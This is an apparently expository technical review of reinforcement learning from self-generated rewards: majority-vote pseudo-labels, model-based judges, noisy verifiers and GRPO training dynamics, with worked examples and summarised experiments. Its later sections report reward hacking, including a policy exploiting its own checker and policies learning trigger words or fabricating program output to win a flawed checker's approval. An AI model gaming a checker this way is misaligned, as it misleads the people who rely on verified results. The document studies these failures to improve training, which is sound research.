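Taking more votes made the collapse come sooner. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that extra votes can't correct the label when the policy's most common answer is wrong. They only reduce sampling error, where the votes miss the policy's most common answer, and this error shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If a problem has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority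 answer among 9 votes is wrong 73% of the time, and among 99 votes about 98% of the time.

Wrong labels appear to drive the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority labels and found that training stayed stable when the answer key was used to mask the wrong ones. Without the mask, label accuracy declined before performance dropped sharply. This decline cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions, which treat each problem separately and keep its majority answer fixed. In a real model, all problems share the same weights, so reinforcing an error on one problem can change the majority answer on another.

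### What happens on single problems

To see the effect without this interference, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident, but its greedy response stayed right or stayed wrong. The greedy response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. In the two that improved, the highest-reward response was usually right even when the greedy response was wrong. In the one that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

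They then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two others. Training reinforced the errors on the six, yet both test problems went from wrong to right. Those two had also improved when the model was trained on them directly. The experiment shows that sharpening carries over from one problem to another, and it helped here because the model's confidence on the test problems already favored correct answers.

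Whether training collapses also depends on the size of the training set. In runs of 600 steps each, training collapsed on subsets of 512 or more problems but not on subsets of 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The KL divergence from the base model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

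They also tested an extreme case, using 32 problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps none of the labels was right, but scores on two outside benchmarks still rose, so correct labels cannot explain the gain. Some of it may have little to do with confidence either. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

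### How wrong labels can give mostly right rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by majority vote on the unlabelled questions of the test itself. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, only 37% of its majority labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. These often-repeated figures seem to make it unnecessary for a model's confidence to match its correctness.

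The two figures are compatible because the wrong answers were scattered. The base model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly earns 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The reward is wrong only for responses that match the wrong label and responses that are right. For both figures to hold, these must make up only about 13% of the responses to problems with a wrong label (0.08/0.63). *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap for a variant that puts the rewards into the prompt, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct on the same benchmark.

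But 92% is less impressive than it looks. The model was right in 12.9% of its responses before training, so a reward of 0 for everything would have been correct about 87% of the time. Nor does a high share of correct rewards mean that training moves in the right direction. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 4 are right, and 50 are scattered over other wrong answers. The rewards are 78% correct, but every positive reward goes to the same error, and the four right responses are penalised exactly as much as the fifty wrong ones. Repeating the exact update at β = 1 gives:

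| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers (correctly rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
| 1 | 33% | 5% | 62% |
| 2 | 58% | 3% | 39% |
| 3 | 79% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 91% | 1% | 8% |

Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that are correct, falls during training as the scattered errors that kept it high disappear. Once all responses to a problem agree, their rewards are correct exactly when the label is correct, so reward accuracy falls to label accuracy. In the run by Zuo and colleagues, reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

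The premise explains the improvement better than lucky hits do. The labels are only 37% accurate, but that is almost three times the accuracy of a single response (12.9%). A policy that always gave its initial majority answer would therefore already reach about 37%, and training took the model to 40.2%.

### The gains at test time

These gains are large, and other groups find them too. The same model's average score on AIME 2024, AMC (another mathematics competition), MATH-500 and a graduate-level science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested majority-vote training on 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three seeds each, and measured an average gain of 20.4 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on the science test, and a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

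Some models also ended training more accurate than their initial majority vote, which is the end point given by the theorem. He and colleagues report that a vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses after training were right 68.1% of the time. (Their appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right during training. Shared weights probably caused these changes, in this case raising accuracy.

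Part of the gain may come from the form of the responses rather than better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a suspiciously small difference. Training raised these to 71.2% and 39.2%, and cut the average response on the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have kept generating text past an answer it could reach. Memorised test questions are another concern. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. They also cite a study of three models in which average accuracy held steady or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

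### A reward from checking

He and colleagues also tried a judge reward, with the same model as policy and judge, instead of a reward based on the policy's confidence in its answers. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They prompted the model to write an expression, then prompted it again to check that expression, and used its verdict of true or false as the reward.

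The 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, trained on 4,000 puzzles, both reached higher accuracy than with average log-probability as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered and settled above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. A version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions started above 60% and passed 80%.

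The result shows that a model's verdicts can support training where its confidence does not, at least when checking is much easier than solving. Countdown is close to an ideal case because the checker only has to confirm which numbers appear and do the arithmetic. Even so, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. He et al. argue that external checks do not degrade as the policy improves. That is true of a compiler but not necessarily of a language model's verdicts, and the temporary drop at step 200 is a reason for caution.

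### What the starting model must bring

Collapse under the majority vote depends heavily on the starting model, so He and colleagues propose using its timing to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on an answer key. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, meaning that nearly all responses agree on wrong answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The test used settings chosen to speed up collapse and took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it is meant to predict. Qwen3-1.7B collapsed later than Qwen3-4B, so the collapse step does not simply track model size.

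According to the paper, this measurement needs no answer key, but the paper defines reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the true answer. Finding the collapse step therefore requires an answer key, even though training doesn't.

Sharpening alone requires only that the starting model's most common answer be right on a larger share of prompts than a single response is on average. The AIME model met this condition, with 37% against 12.9%, although most of its labels were wrong. Long training on a large set also requires that wrong majority answers not spread to problems the model would otherwise get right, and no starting model is known to guarantee that.

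Agreement among the responses cannot show whether either condition holds, because a decisive majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. A developer has to test the model on a sample of prompts with known answers, drawn from the task it will train on. Open-ended tasks usually have no known answers, and their responses often lack a short final answer to vote on.

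## Which steps of the proof fail for a judge's verdict

This section repeats the proof by Fu and colleagues with the judge's score s(x, y) in place of log π_t(y|x), to show how much of the likelihood guarantee carries over to a judge. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues, who describe judging as less amenable to theoretical analysis, do this, so the derivations and numerical examples below are not published results unless a source is named.

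Much of the algebra still holds when the reward is a judge's verdict. The exact update multiplies the old policy by exp(s/β) whatever the reward is, so score differences still equal the reward differences that DPO implies. An error bound on the old policy's responses still carries over to the new policy's responses when multiplied by the square root of an average likelihood ratio. If there is a gap below the top score, a small shortfall in average score still means that low-scoring responses have little probability. The problems come from the proof's assumptions about the reward. In the table, "the favourite" means the response with the highest reward.

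| Premise | Log-probability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The favourite is the response the policy samples most | The favourite can be very rare |
| Uniqueness | Exact ties are negligible | Integer grades often tie |
| Exactness | A formula gives the same value every time | Verdicts vary with prompt, order and sampling |
| Realizability | The target depends only on the old policy | The target also depends on the judge |
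| Contraction | Each round strengthens the next round's favourite | The next round's favourite may be another response, or several |

### Coverage

Suppose that on every prompt the mode has probability 0.5, while the response the judge scores highest has probability 0.0001. Then κ0 is 2, but the proof now requires the average of one divided by the probability of the judge's top response, which is 10,000. The number of samples needed for a given bound is proportional to this average, so it rises 5,000-fold. A group of 64 responses has a 0.6% chance of containing the judge's top response, and best-of-N selection needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of including it.

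κ0 can also make the problem look too hard. If the judge gives its top grade to one response in ten, training only has to find one of these, and the coverage term is 10. The same policy may have a κ0 of 37,600, as in the earlier example of a 100-token mode. So κ0 says little about how hard it is to train against a judge.

Huang and colleagues note that their lower bound also applies to self-rewards in general, because log-probability is a special case. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed with any particular judge. Their sample count also leaves out the computation that judging adds. A model computes the probability of a response while writing it, but a verdict takes a separate run of the judge.

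A judge can work properly and still favour a response that the policy rarely writes. If the judge's only favourite were always the policy's most likely response, strong optimisation would produce the same policy as sharpening. Any improvement beyond sharpening has to come from responses that the policy currently writes less often than its most likely one.

### Ties

Fu and colleagues dismiss exact ties because they form a set of measure zero in models with continuous parameters. That is reasonable for products of many token probabilities, but a judge that grades from 0 to 5 in whole points has only six possible verdicts, so at least two of any seven responses must tie. Averaging three such grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, allows only 16 values. Weighting each possible grade by the probability the judge assigns to it removes nearly all exact ties, but two responses can still score 4.31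 and 4.30, and the proof's bound grows as the gap between scores shrinks.

Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening allows for ties by treating the top-scoring responses as a set. With whole-number grades, responses in this set score at least one point higher than all others, so training can still be shown to concentrate the policy's probability on the set. But the result doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability within the set, where a correct answer may share the top grade with one that only looks correct.

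### Inexact and inconsistent verdicts

The proof needs exact rewards to show that training reaches zero loss. Training fits the score differences between pairs of responses. With exact rewards, the exact solution reproduces every difference in the training data, so its training loss is zero, and the policy that training returns must also have zero training loss. A policy with zero loss on many random pairs is unlikely to be far wrong on new pairs from the same source. But if a judge grades the same response 4 on one call and 3 on the next, no policy can reproduce every difference, and the zero-loss step fails.

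Random variation in a judge's grades is manageable if the errors average to zero for every response and are independent between calls. Standard results on least-squares regression then restore the 1/√n rate with a larger constant, and training approaches the best policy for the judge's average grade. Real judges don't fit these conditions well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites evidence that model-based verifiers have positional bias and are sensitive to prompt phrasing, and concludes that their noise is neither uniform nor independent.

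A developer can make the verdicts repeatable by fixing the prompt, the order of the responses and the random seed. This satisfies the exactness premise, but it also preserves any bias that the chosen prompt and order produce, and training then optimises the biased score without error.

Some sets of verdicts do not correspond to any score. A judge that compares two responses at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The proof treats each verdict as a difference between scores, such as s(A) − s(B), and these differences must add up to zero around the cycle. If each preference counts as +1, the verdicts add up to 3 instead. The closest fit gives all three responses the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the comparisons.

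When verdicts are noisy, best-of-N selection also loses the advantage of needing no margin. Suppose one of 50 responses deserves a 4 and the other 49 deserve a 3, and each verdict is one point too high 10% of the time and one point too low 10% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the best response is selected only 26% of the time, because about five of the others also receive a 4.

### A target the policy may not be able to represent

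Under the likelihood reward, the exact update raises the policy's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. In a linear softmax model, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩), where φ lists the known features of the prompt and response and θ holds the parameters. Raising this probability to a power multiplies θ by a constant, so the updated policy stays in the same class of models if the class allows large enough parameters.

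With a judge, the exponent becomes ⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩ + s(x, y)/β. The model can represent this target only if the judge's score is a linear function of the same features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. If the judge checks citations, for example, the features must contain information about whether the citations are correct.

Transformers can represent many more functions, but they generate one token at a time. To match the exact update, the policy must multiply the probability of each possible next token by a factor proportional to the average of exp(s/β) over all possible continuations of the response. The first token's probability therefore depends on how the judge would grade finished responses. Matching the exact update on new prompts may be impossible if the judge is given a reference answer that the policy cannot derive. Training then returns the closest fit it can find,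 and the proof doesn't bound the distance between that fit and the exact update.

### Repeating the update with a frozen judge

Suppose that the judge stays the same in every round and that each KL penalty refers to the previous round's policy, as in the loop that Fu and colleagues analyse. Then

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β)

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(T · s(x, y)/β)

The second line is the result of applying the first line T times. It is also the exact solution for one round at β/T, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.1.

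Separate rounds can still make the target easier to approximate by sampling, even though ten rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.1. Suppose the favourite response starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and scores one point higher than every other response. At β = 1, its probability is 1.5% after five rounds and 69% after ten. It therefore appears often in the samples for later rounds, whereas a single round at β = 0.1 uses only the base model's samples, where it is rare.

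Dividing the second line for one response by the same line for another gives their odds:

π_T(y|x) / π_T(y'|x) = π_0(y|x) / π_0(y'|x) · exp(T · (s(x, y) − s(x, y'))/β)

If the two scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds never change. To see the effect, take the earlier prompt with three answers and a judge that gives A a 3 and both B and C a 4, with β = 1:

| | Answer A (grade 3) | Answer B (grade 4) | Answer C (grade 4) |
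|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Round 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Round 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Round 3 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under the likelihood reward, three rounds raised the probability of A to 98%. With this judge, no answer ever exceeds 60%, so at δ = 0.2 this prompt still fails the theorem's criterion no matter how many rounds and samples the developer uses. If every prompt looks like this one, the theorem's conclusion is false for this judge. If B is correct and C is wrong, accuracy stops rising at 60%.

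The log-odds between two answers also grow at different speeds. At β = 1, the likelihood loop doubles them in each round, because a more confident policy produces larger reward differences. A frozen judge adds a fixed amount in each round.

When the judge changes between rounds, as it does when the current policy grades its own answers, the sum of its scores over the rounds replaces T · s. This removes the main support for the contraction argument. In the likelihood loop, the highest-scoring response in each round is the current mode, which the previous round has usually just strengthened. A changed judge may give its highest score to a response that earlier rounds suppressed. At β = 0.1, a one-point deficit in a single round divides a response's odds by about 22,000, so the policy may never sample that response for the new judge to grade.

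### Two ways to lose quality

Even if all five premises held, the proof would show only that the policy earns high scores. To connect scores with true quality, let Q(π) be the average true quality of a policy's responses and S(π) their average score from the judge, on the same scale. Their difference, E(π) = S(π) − Q(π), is the amount by which the judge overrates the policy. Let π̂ be the trained policy and π° a policy that the designer would have liked to reach. Then

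Q(π°) − Q(π̂) = [S(π°) − S(π̂)] + [E(π̂) − E(π°)]

The first bracket is the optimisation error, the amount by which the trained policy falls short on the judge's scale. The second is the judge's error on the trained policy's responses relative to its error on the responses the designer wanted. A judge that adds half a point to every score does no harm, because the half points cancel.

The example of the rare trick, which the judge scored above good answers, shows how the two terms behave. Let π° always give a good answer:

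| | Loss in true quality | Optimisation error | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.20 | 1.17 |

Both terms fall at first. With stronger optimisation, the first term becomes negative because the trained policy's outputs score higher than good answers, while the second grows until it accounts for the whole loss.

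The likelihood theorems have no second term because they define success without reference to true quality, which amounts to assuming that the reward is correct. In practice, the reward still has errors, which appear as a mismatch between a model's confidence and its correctness.

For a judge, this second term is the harder one to bound. More training samples reduce the optimisation error but not the judge's error. A developer also cannot measure the judge's error before training, because it is an average over responses that the trained policy will write. Training favours high scores, so those responses will include a disproportionate share that the judge overrates. Proving that the term stays small requires a limit on how far the policy can move toward overrated responses, such as a bound on likelihood ratios.

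### A guarantee that assumes a correct check

*A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* avoids two of these problems by using scores only as a filter. In each round, the policy answers a set of questions, and training keeps the answers that score at least τ and fine-tunes on them. Ties don't matter, since every accepted answer counts equally. The pass rate takes over the role of κ0. With one answer per question, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − ρ,

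average reward of the next policy ≥ τ · (1 − (p_avg/p_min) · √(2 log(|Π|/ρ) / n_acc))

Here p_avg is the average pass rate over questions, p_min is the lowest pass rate on any question, and n_acc is the number of accepted answers. The theorem requires p_min to be above zero and the set of policies Π to contain the filtered distribution.

The guarantee depends heavily on the lowest pass rate. With 10,000 accepted answers, log(|Π|/ρ) = 20 and an average pass rate of 50%, the guarantee is 0.68τ if the hardest question has a pass rate of 10%. If that rate is 1%, the right side is negative and there is no guarantee. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raises the chance of an accepted answer on the 1% question to 15%, which gives a guarantee of at least 0.57τ for the same number of accepted answers.

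For several rounds with right-or-wrong rewards, the theory also assumes that the pass rate on nearly every question is at least a constant fraction of the average. Read literally, the assumption covers every possible distribution of questions, so the hardest question's pass rate would have to be within a constant factor of the easiest one's. Under this assumption, the guaranteed accuracy can rise from round to round, but only if the starting accuracy is moderate. For example, with 10,000 questions per round, 5% of questions exempt from the assumption, and a constant of 0.5 (with log(|Π|/ρ) = 20 and a 5% failure probability for the estimated pass rate), a starting accuracy of 30% gives guarantees of 71%, 80% and 81% over three rounds. If the starting accuracy is 3%, the guarantee falls below 1%, and if it is 90%, the guarantee drops to 82%.

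The experiments, in which answer keys supplied the rewards, show a similar pattern. After three rounds, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 2.96% to 2.68% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, while Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7%. On an easy set of problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. Qwen3-8B gained about three points on GSM8K with 2,400 questions per round but fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600. Answer keys leave little room for wrong verdicts, so this drop shows how much damage optimisation error can do without a faulty judge.

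The theory measures success by the same reward that filters the answers, so it does not account for the judge's error. Its appendix says that extending the theory to noisy rewards requires an explicit relationship between the noisy and clean rewards, and leaves this to future work. It also notes that a self-verification signal may depend on the current model's abilities, in which case the relationship would change during training.

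The missing piece for a yes-or-no judge is a bound on true accuracy, which is at least the judge's pass rate minus the share of responses it wrongly accepts. That share must be measured on the trained policy's responses, so a false-positive rate measured before training isn't enough.

### The variance inequality

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, keeps the true score separate from the score used for training. The paper writes each update as the sum of four parts: a multiple a of the gradient of the true score, noise from sampling responses, noise from the judge's errors, and a systematic bias. It then asks when one small step raises the true score on average. A sufficient condition is

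a‖g‖² > (ηL/2) · (a²‖g‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

where g is the gradient of the true score, η is the step size, L bounds the curvature, and σ_G² and σ_V² are the variances of the sampling noise and the judge's noise. The left side is the expected gain per unit of step size, and the right side is the loss that curvature can cause when the step is large or noisy.

The derivation assumes that the true score is smooth, that both kinds of noise average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with g, and that the bias is negligible. Under these assumptions, noise only limits the step size. With ‖g‖² = 1, a = 0.5, L = 1 and both variances equal to 10, any step below 0.049 satisfies the condition. A noiseless judge raises this limit to 0.098. Chojecki advises practitioners to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator, but acknowledges that both kinds of noise have the same effect in the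 inequality. The advice depends on the separate claim that a judge's noise is usually easier to reduce than the generator's.

The paper also argues that a model checking its own answers faces a "Hallucination Barrier" because its judging is as noisy as its writing. The inequality only weakly supports this. The argument sets *a* close to 1, which assumes that the self-judge points in the right direction on average, and another result in the paper guarantees improvement for any positive *a* if the step is small enough. The inequality is also only a sufficient condition, so violating it doesn't show that training fails.

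Averaging several judges helps under similarly strict conditions. Chojecki proves that averaging M judges divides the variance of the noise by M if their errors are independent and average to zero. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges leaves 55% of the variance, compared with 10% if the errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

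The neglected bias matters more than the noise. Including the bias b in the calculation makes the expected gain per unit of step size a‖g‖² + ⟨g, b⟩. If b has a large enough component opposite g, this sum is negative, and even a very small step makes the policy worse on average. Whether the sum is positive for a particular judge has to be determined empirically, because it doesn't follow from the inequality.

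Whether raising the judge's score also raises true quality can change during training. Under the exact update, as 1/β grows, true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the judge's score and true quality over the current policy's responses. In the rare-trick example, this covariance starts at +0.15 and turns negative once β falls below about 0.11. By then few poor responses remain, and the main difference left is between good answers and tricks. Chojecki describes such a decline with a formula in which a falls faster when the parameters move faster, but presents it as a heuristic, and the theorem itself covers only a single step.

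## How random and systematic judge errors affect training

If a judge can only accept or reject, it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong response that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

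J = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong responses equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones has a negative J. If a fraction p of the policy's responses to a prompt are wrong, the covariance between the judge's verdict and correctness is J · p(1 − p). This covariance has the same sign as J, so the sign of J determines whether a small optimisation step helps.

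A real judge's J can be well below 1. Gupta and Joshi cite Cai and colleagues, who measured how well a language model checked answers to MATH-500 problems. The model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so its J was 1 − 0.162 − 0.336, or about 0.50.

### What the group baseline leaves

On average, a right response earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is J, and the average over a large group is FPR + J(1 − p). GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which leaves

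right response: J · p

wrong response: −J · (1 − p)

The false-positive rate no longer appears as a separate term. A perfect judge would leave p and −(1 − p), so the judge's errors multiply the whole signal by J. When half the responses are wrong, the MATH-500 judge leaves +0.25 and −0.25, while a perfect judge would leave +0.5 and −0.5.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. For a large group, this is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − FNR − J · p is the share of responses the judge accepts. The gap between right and wrong responses becomes J/σ(p).

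### The law of motion

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into an equation for how p changes during training. They assume small steps, and error rates that depend only on whether a response is right. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong response. An average GRPO step changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p) · J/σ(p), and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

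dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy produces both kinds of response. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no systematic direction and only drifts. If J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the policy collapses. With several kinds of right and wrong response, the equation gains another positive factor, and the sign of J still decides the direction.

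When J is positive, noise slows training without changing its end point, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. (Their formula for the ratio of speeds is inverted and should be J, not 1/J.) The estimate leaves out σ(p), which also depends on the errors. Solving the equation for the MATH-500 judge, a calculation not in the paper, gives 2.2 times as many steps as a perfect judge needs to go from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, but 4.2 times as many to go from 50% to 1%. When nearly all responses are right, a perfect judge's rewards barely vary, so dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the standard deviation large and prevent this amplification.

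With a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues show that training settles at an accuracy between the starting policy's and perfection, and that this level depends on J. In the exact update, a perfect judge multiplies the odds of a right response by exp(1/β), while a judge with random errors of this kind multiplies them by exp(J/β). If a policy starts out right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, a perfect judge raises it to 65% and the MATH-500 judge raises it to 41%. Longer training toward the same objective does not close this gap.

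### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the law on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, used unit tests as the true standard, and flipped the verdicts at random. Each figure averages five runs:

| J | FPR | FNR | Validation problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
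| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The results clearly show the change of direction at J = 0. The paper acknowledges that the claim about the end point remains untested because the runs stopped after two passes through the data.

In the two rows at J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to how fast errors vanish late in training, but that would imply the opposite. According to the law, the share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only as 1/t if there are some, so errors should vanish faster under the judge with false positives.

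A better explanation is that learning started faster with false negatives than with false positives. At the start, 87% of responses were wrong. The judge with only false negatives accepted about 4% of responses, giving a σ(p) of 0.19, while the judge with only false positives accepted 74%, giving 0.44. Since the law divides by σ(p), learning started 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. By the same formula, the two speeds are equal when half the responses are right, a level these policies never came near. Above that level, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

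Other experiments give conflicting results on which error is worse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using three seeds per setting. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and concluded instead that false negatives do more damage.

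Their fitted equations support that conclusion only in part. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which ends between 40% and 53% accuracy under a perfect checker, the equation predicts that a 30% false-positive rate lowers final accuracy by 6 points and a 30% false-negative rate lowers it by 2. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which ends between 61% and 68%, false negatives do more harm. That would fit a crossing at one half, but the evidence is weak. Each setting had only one seed, and the larger model's equation predicts that either error alone, at a rate of 30%, raises accuracy by about 8 points, which is hard to believe.

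Mitsuhashi and colleagues also meant to test "rate, not fate". When they increased the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32, the gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted. Their runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and the law predicts a gap under those conditions, so this result doesn't refute it. In their appendix, training with 64 responses per prompt and 30% errors of both kinds beat training with 4 responses and a perfect checker, so extra computation can make up for a good deal of noise.

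### Random errors with the same J

Random errors can come in clusters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared several kinds of clustering on short Python problems with three unit tests each, training on 374 problems and validating on 90. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a penalty for responses that contain no code block. In one setting, each group of responses had a 10% chance of having all its verdicts inverted. In another, the 10% chance applied to each response separately, and both settings have J = 0.8.

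| Final validation reward | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole groups inverted | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Single responses inverted | 0.863 | 0.835 |

Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it (an advantage is a reward after GRPO's normalisation). If each group has a 10% chance of being inverted, the average advantage is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one, and most groups keep their correct ordering. Inverting single responses changes the ordering inside many groups. The difference between the two is plausible but not well established, because the settings with single inversions had only one or two seeds.

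When the noise inverted whole groups, Qwen3 8B lost less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. At 40%, its peak score fell by 8 points. At 50%, where J is zero, it still improved from 0.487 to a peak of about 0.60, because the noise did not affect the penalty for missing code.

A developer who knows the two error rates can correct for them. The adjusted reward (r − FPR)/J averages 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. For the MATH-500 judge, an acceptance then counts as 1.32 and a rejection as −0.67. But GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant shift or rescaling, so the correction has to come after it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the probability of a flipped reward and uses it to remove the bias from the gradient. Such methods assume that errors depend only on whether the response is right.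 Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

### Errors that depend on the response

In all these experiments, errors occurred at random, so the policy could not learn to cause or avoid them. A systematic error depends on a feature of the prompt or response, such as format, length or, when a model judges itself, resemblance to the judge's own writing. The policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Superficial text can fool LLM judges, so they do make such errors.

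J is an average over the policy's current responses, and exploitable errors make it change during training. Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of right responses, 10% of ordinary wrong ones, and every wrong response that contains some trigger. The policy starts with 50% right responses, 49% ordinary wrong ones and 1% with the trigger. Repeating the exact update at β = 1, with the acceptance rates as rewards, gives:

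| Rounds | Right | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with trigger | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | −0.09 |
| 40 | 48% | under 1% | 52% | −0.10 |
| 80 | 2% | under 1% | 98% | −0.10 |

A judge with the same initial J of 0.78 but purely random errors would have taken the policy to nearly 100% accuracy. The fall in accuracy is still consistent with the law of motion, because Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time and J turns negative first. But a J measured before training no longer predicts the outcome.

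### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker that was otherwise exact. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and tested the results on 500 new problems with the exact checker:

| Planted error | Qwen, share correct | OLMo, share correct |
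|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when half its right answers were rejected. Systematic false positives did far more damage. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, and accuracy stalled.

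Words A and B had different effects because each is associated with a different way of writing. Word A often opens a worked solution, and the policy learned to put it before mostly correct arithmetic. Word B appears with computer code, and the policy learned to write a program and then make up its output.

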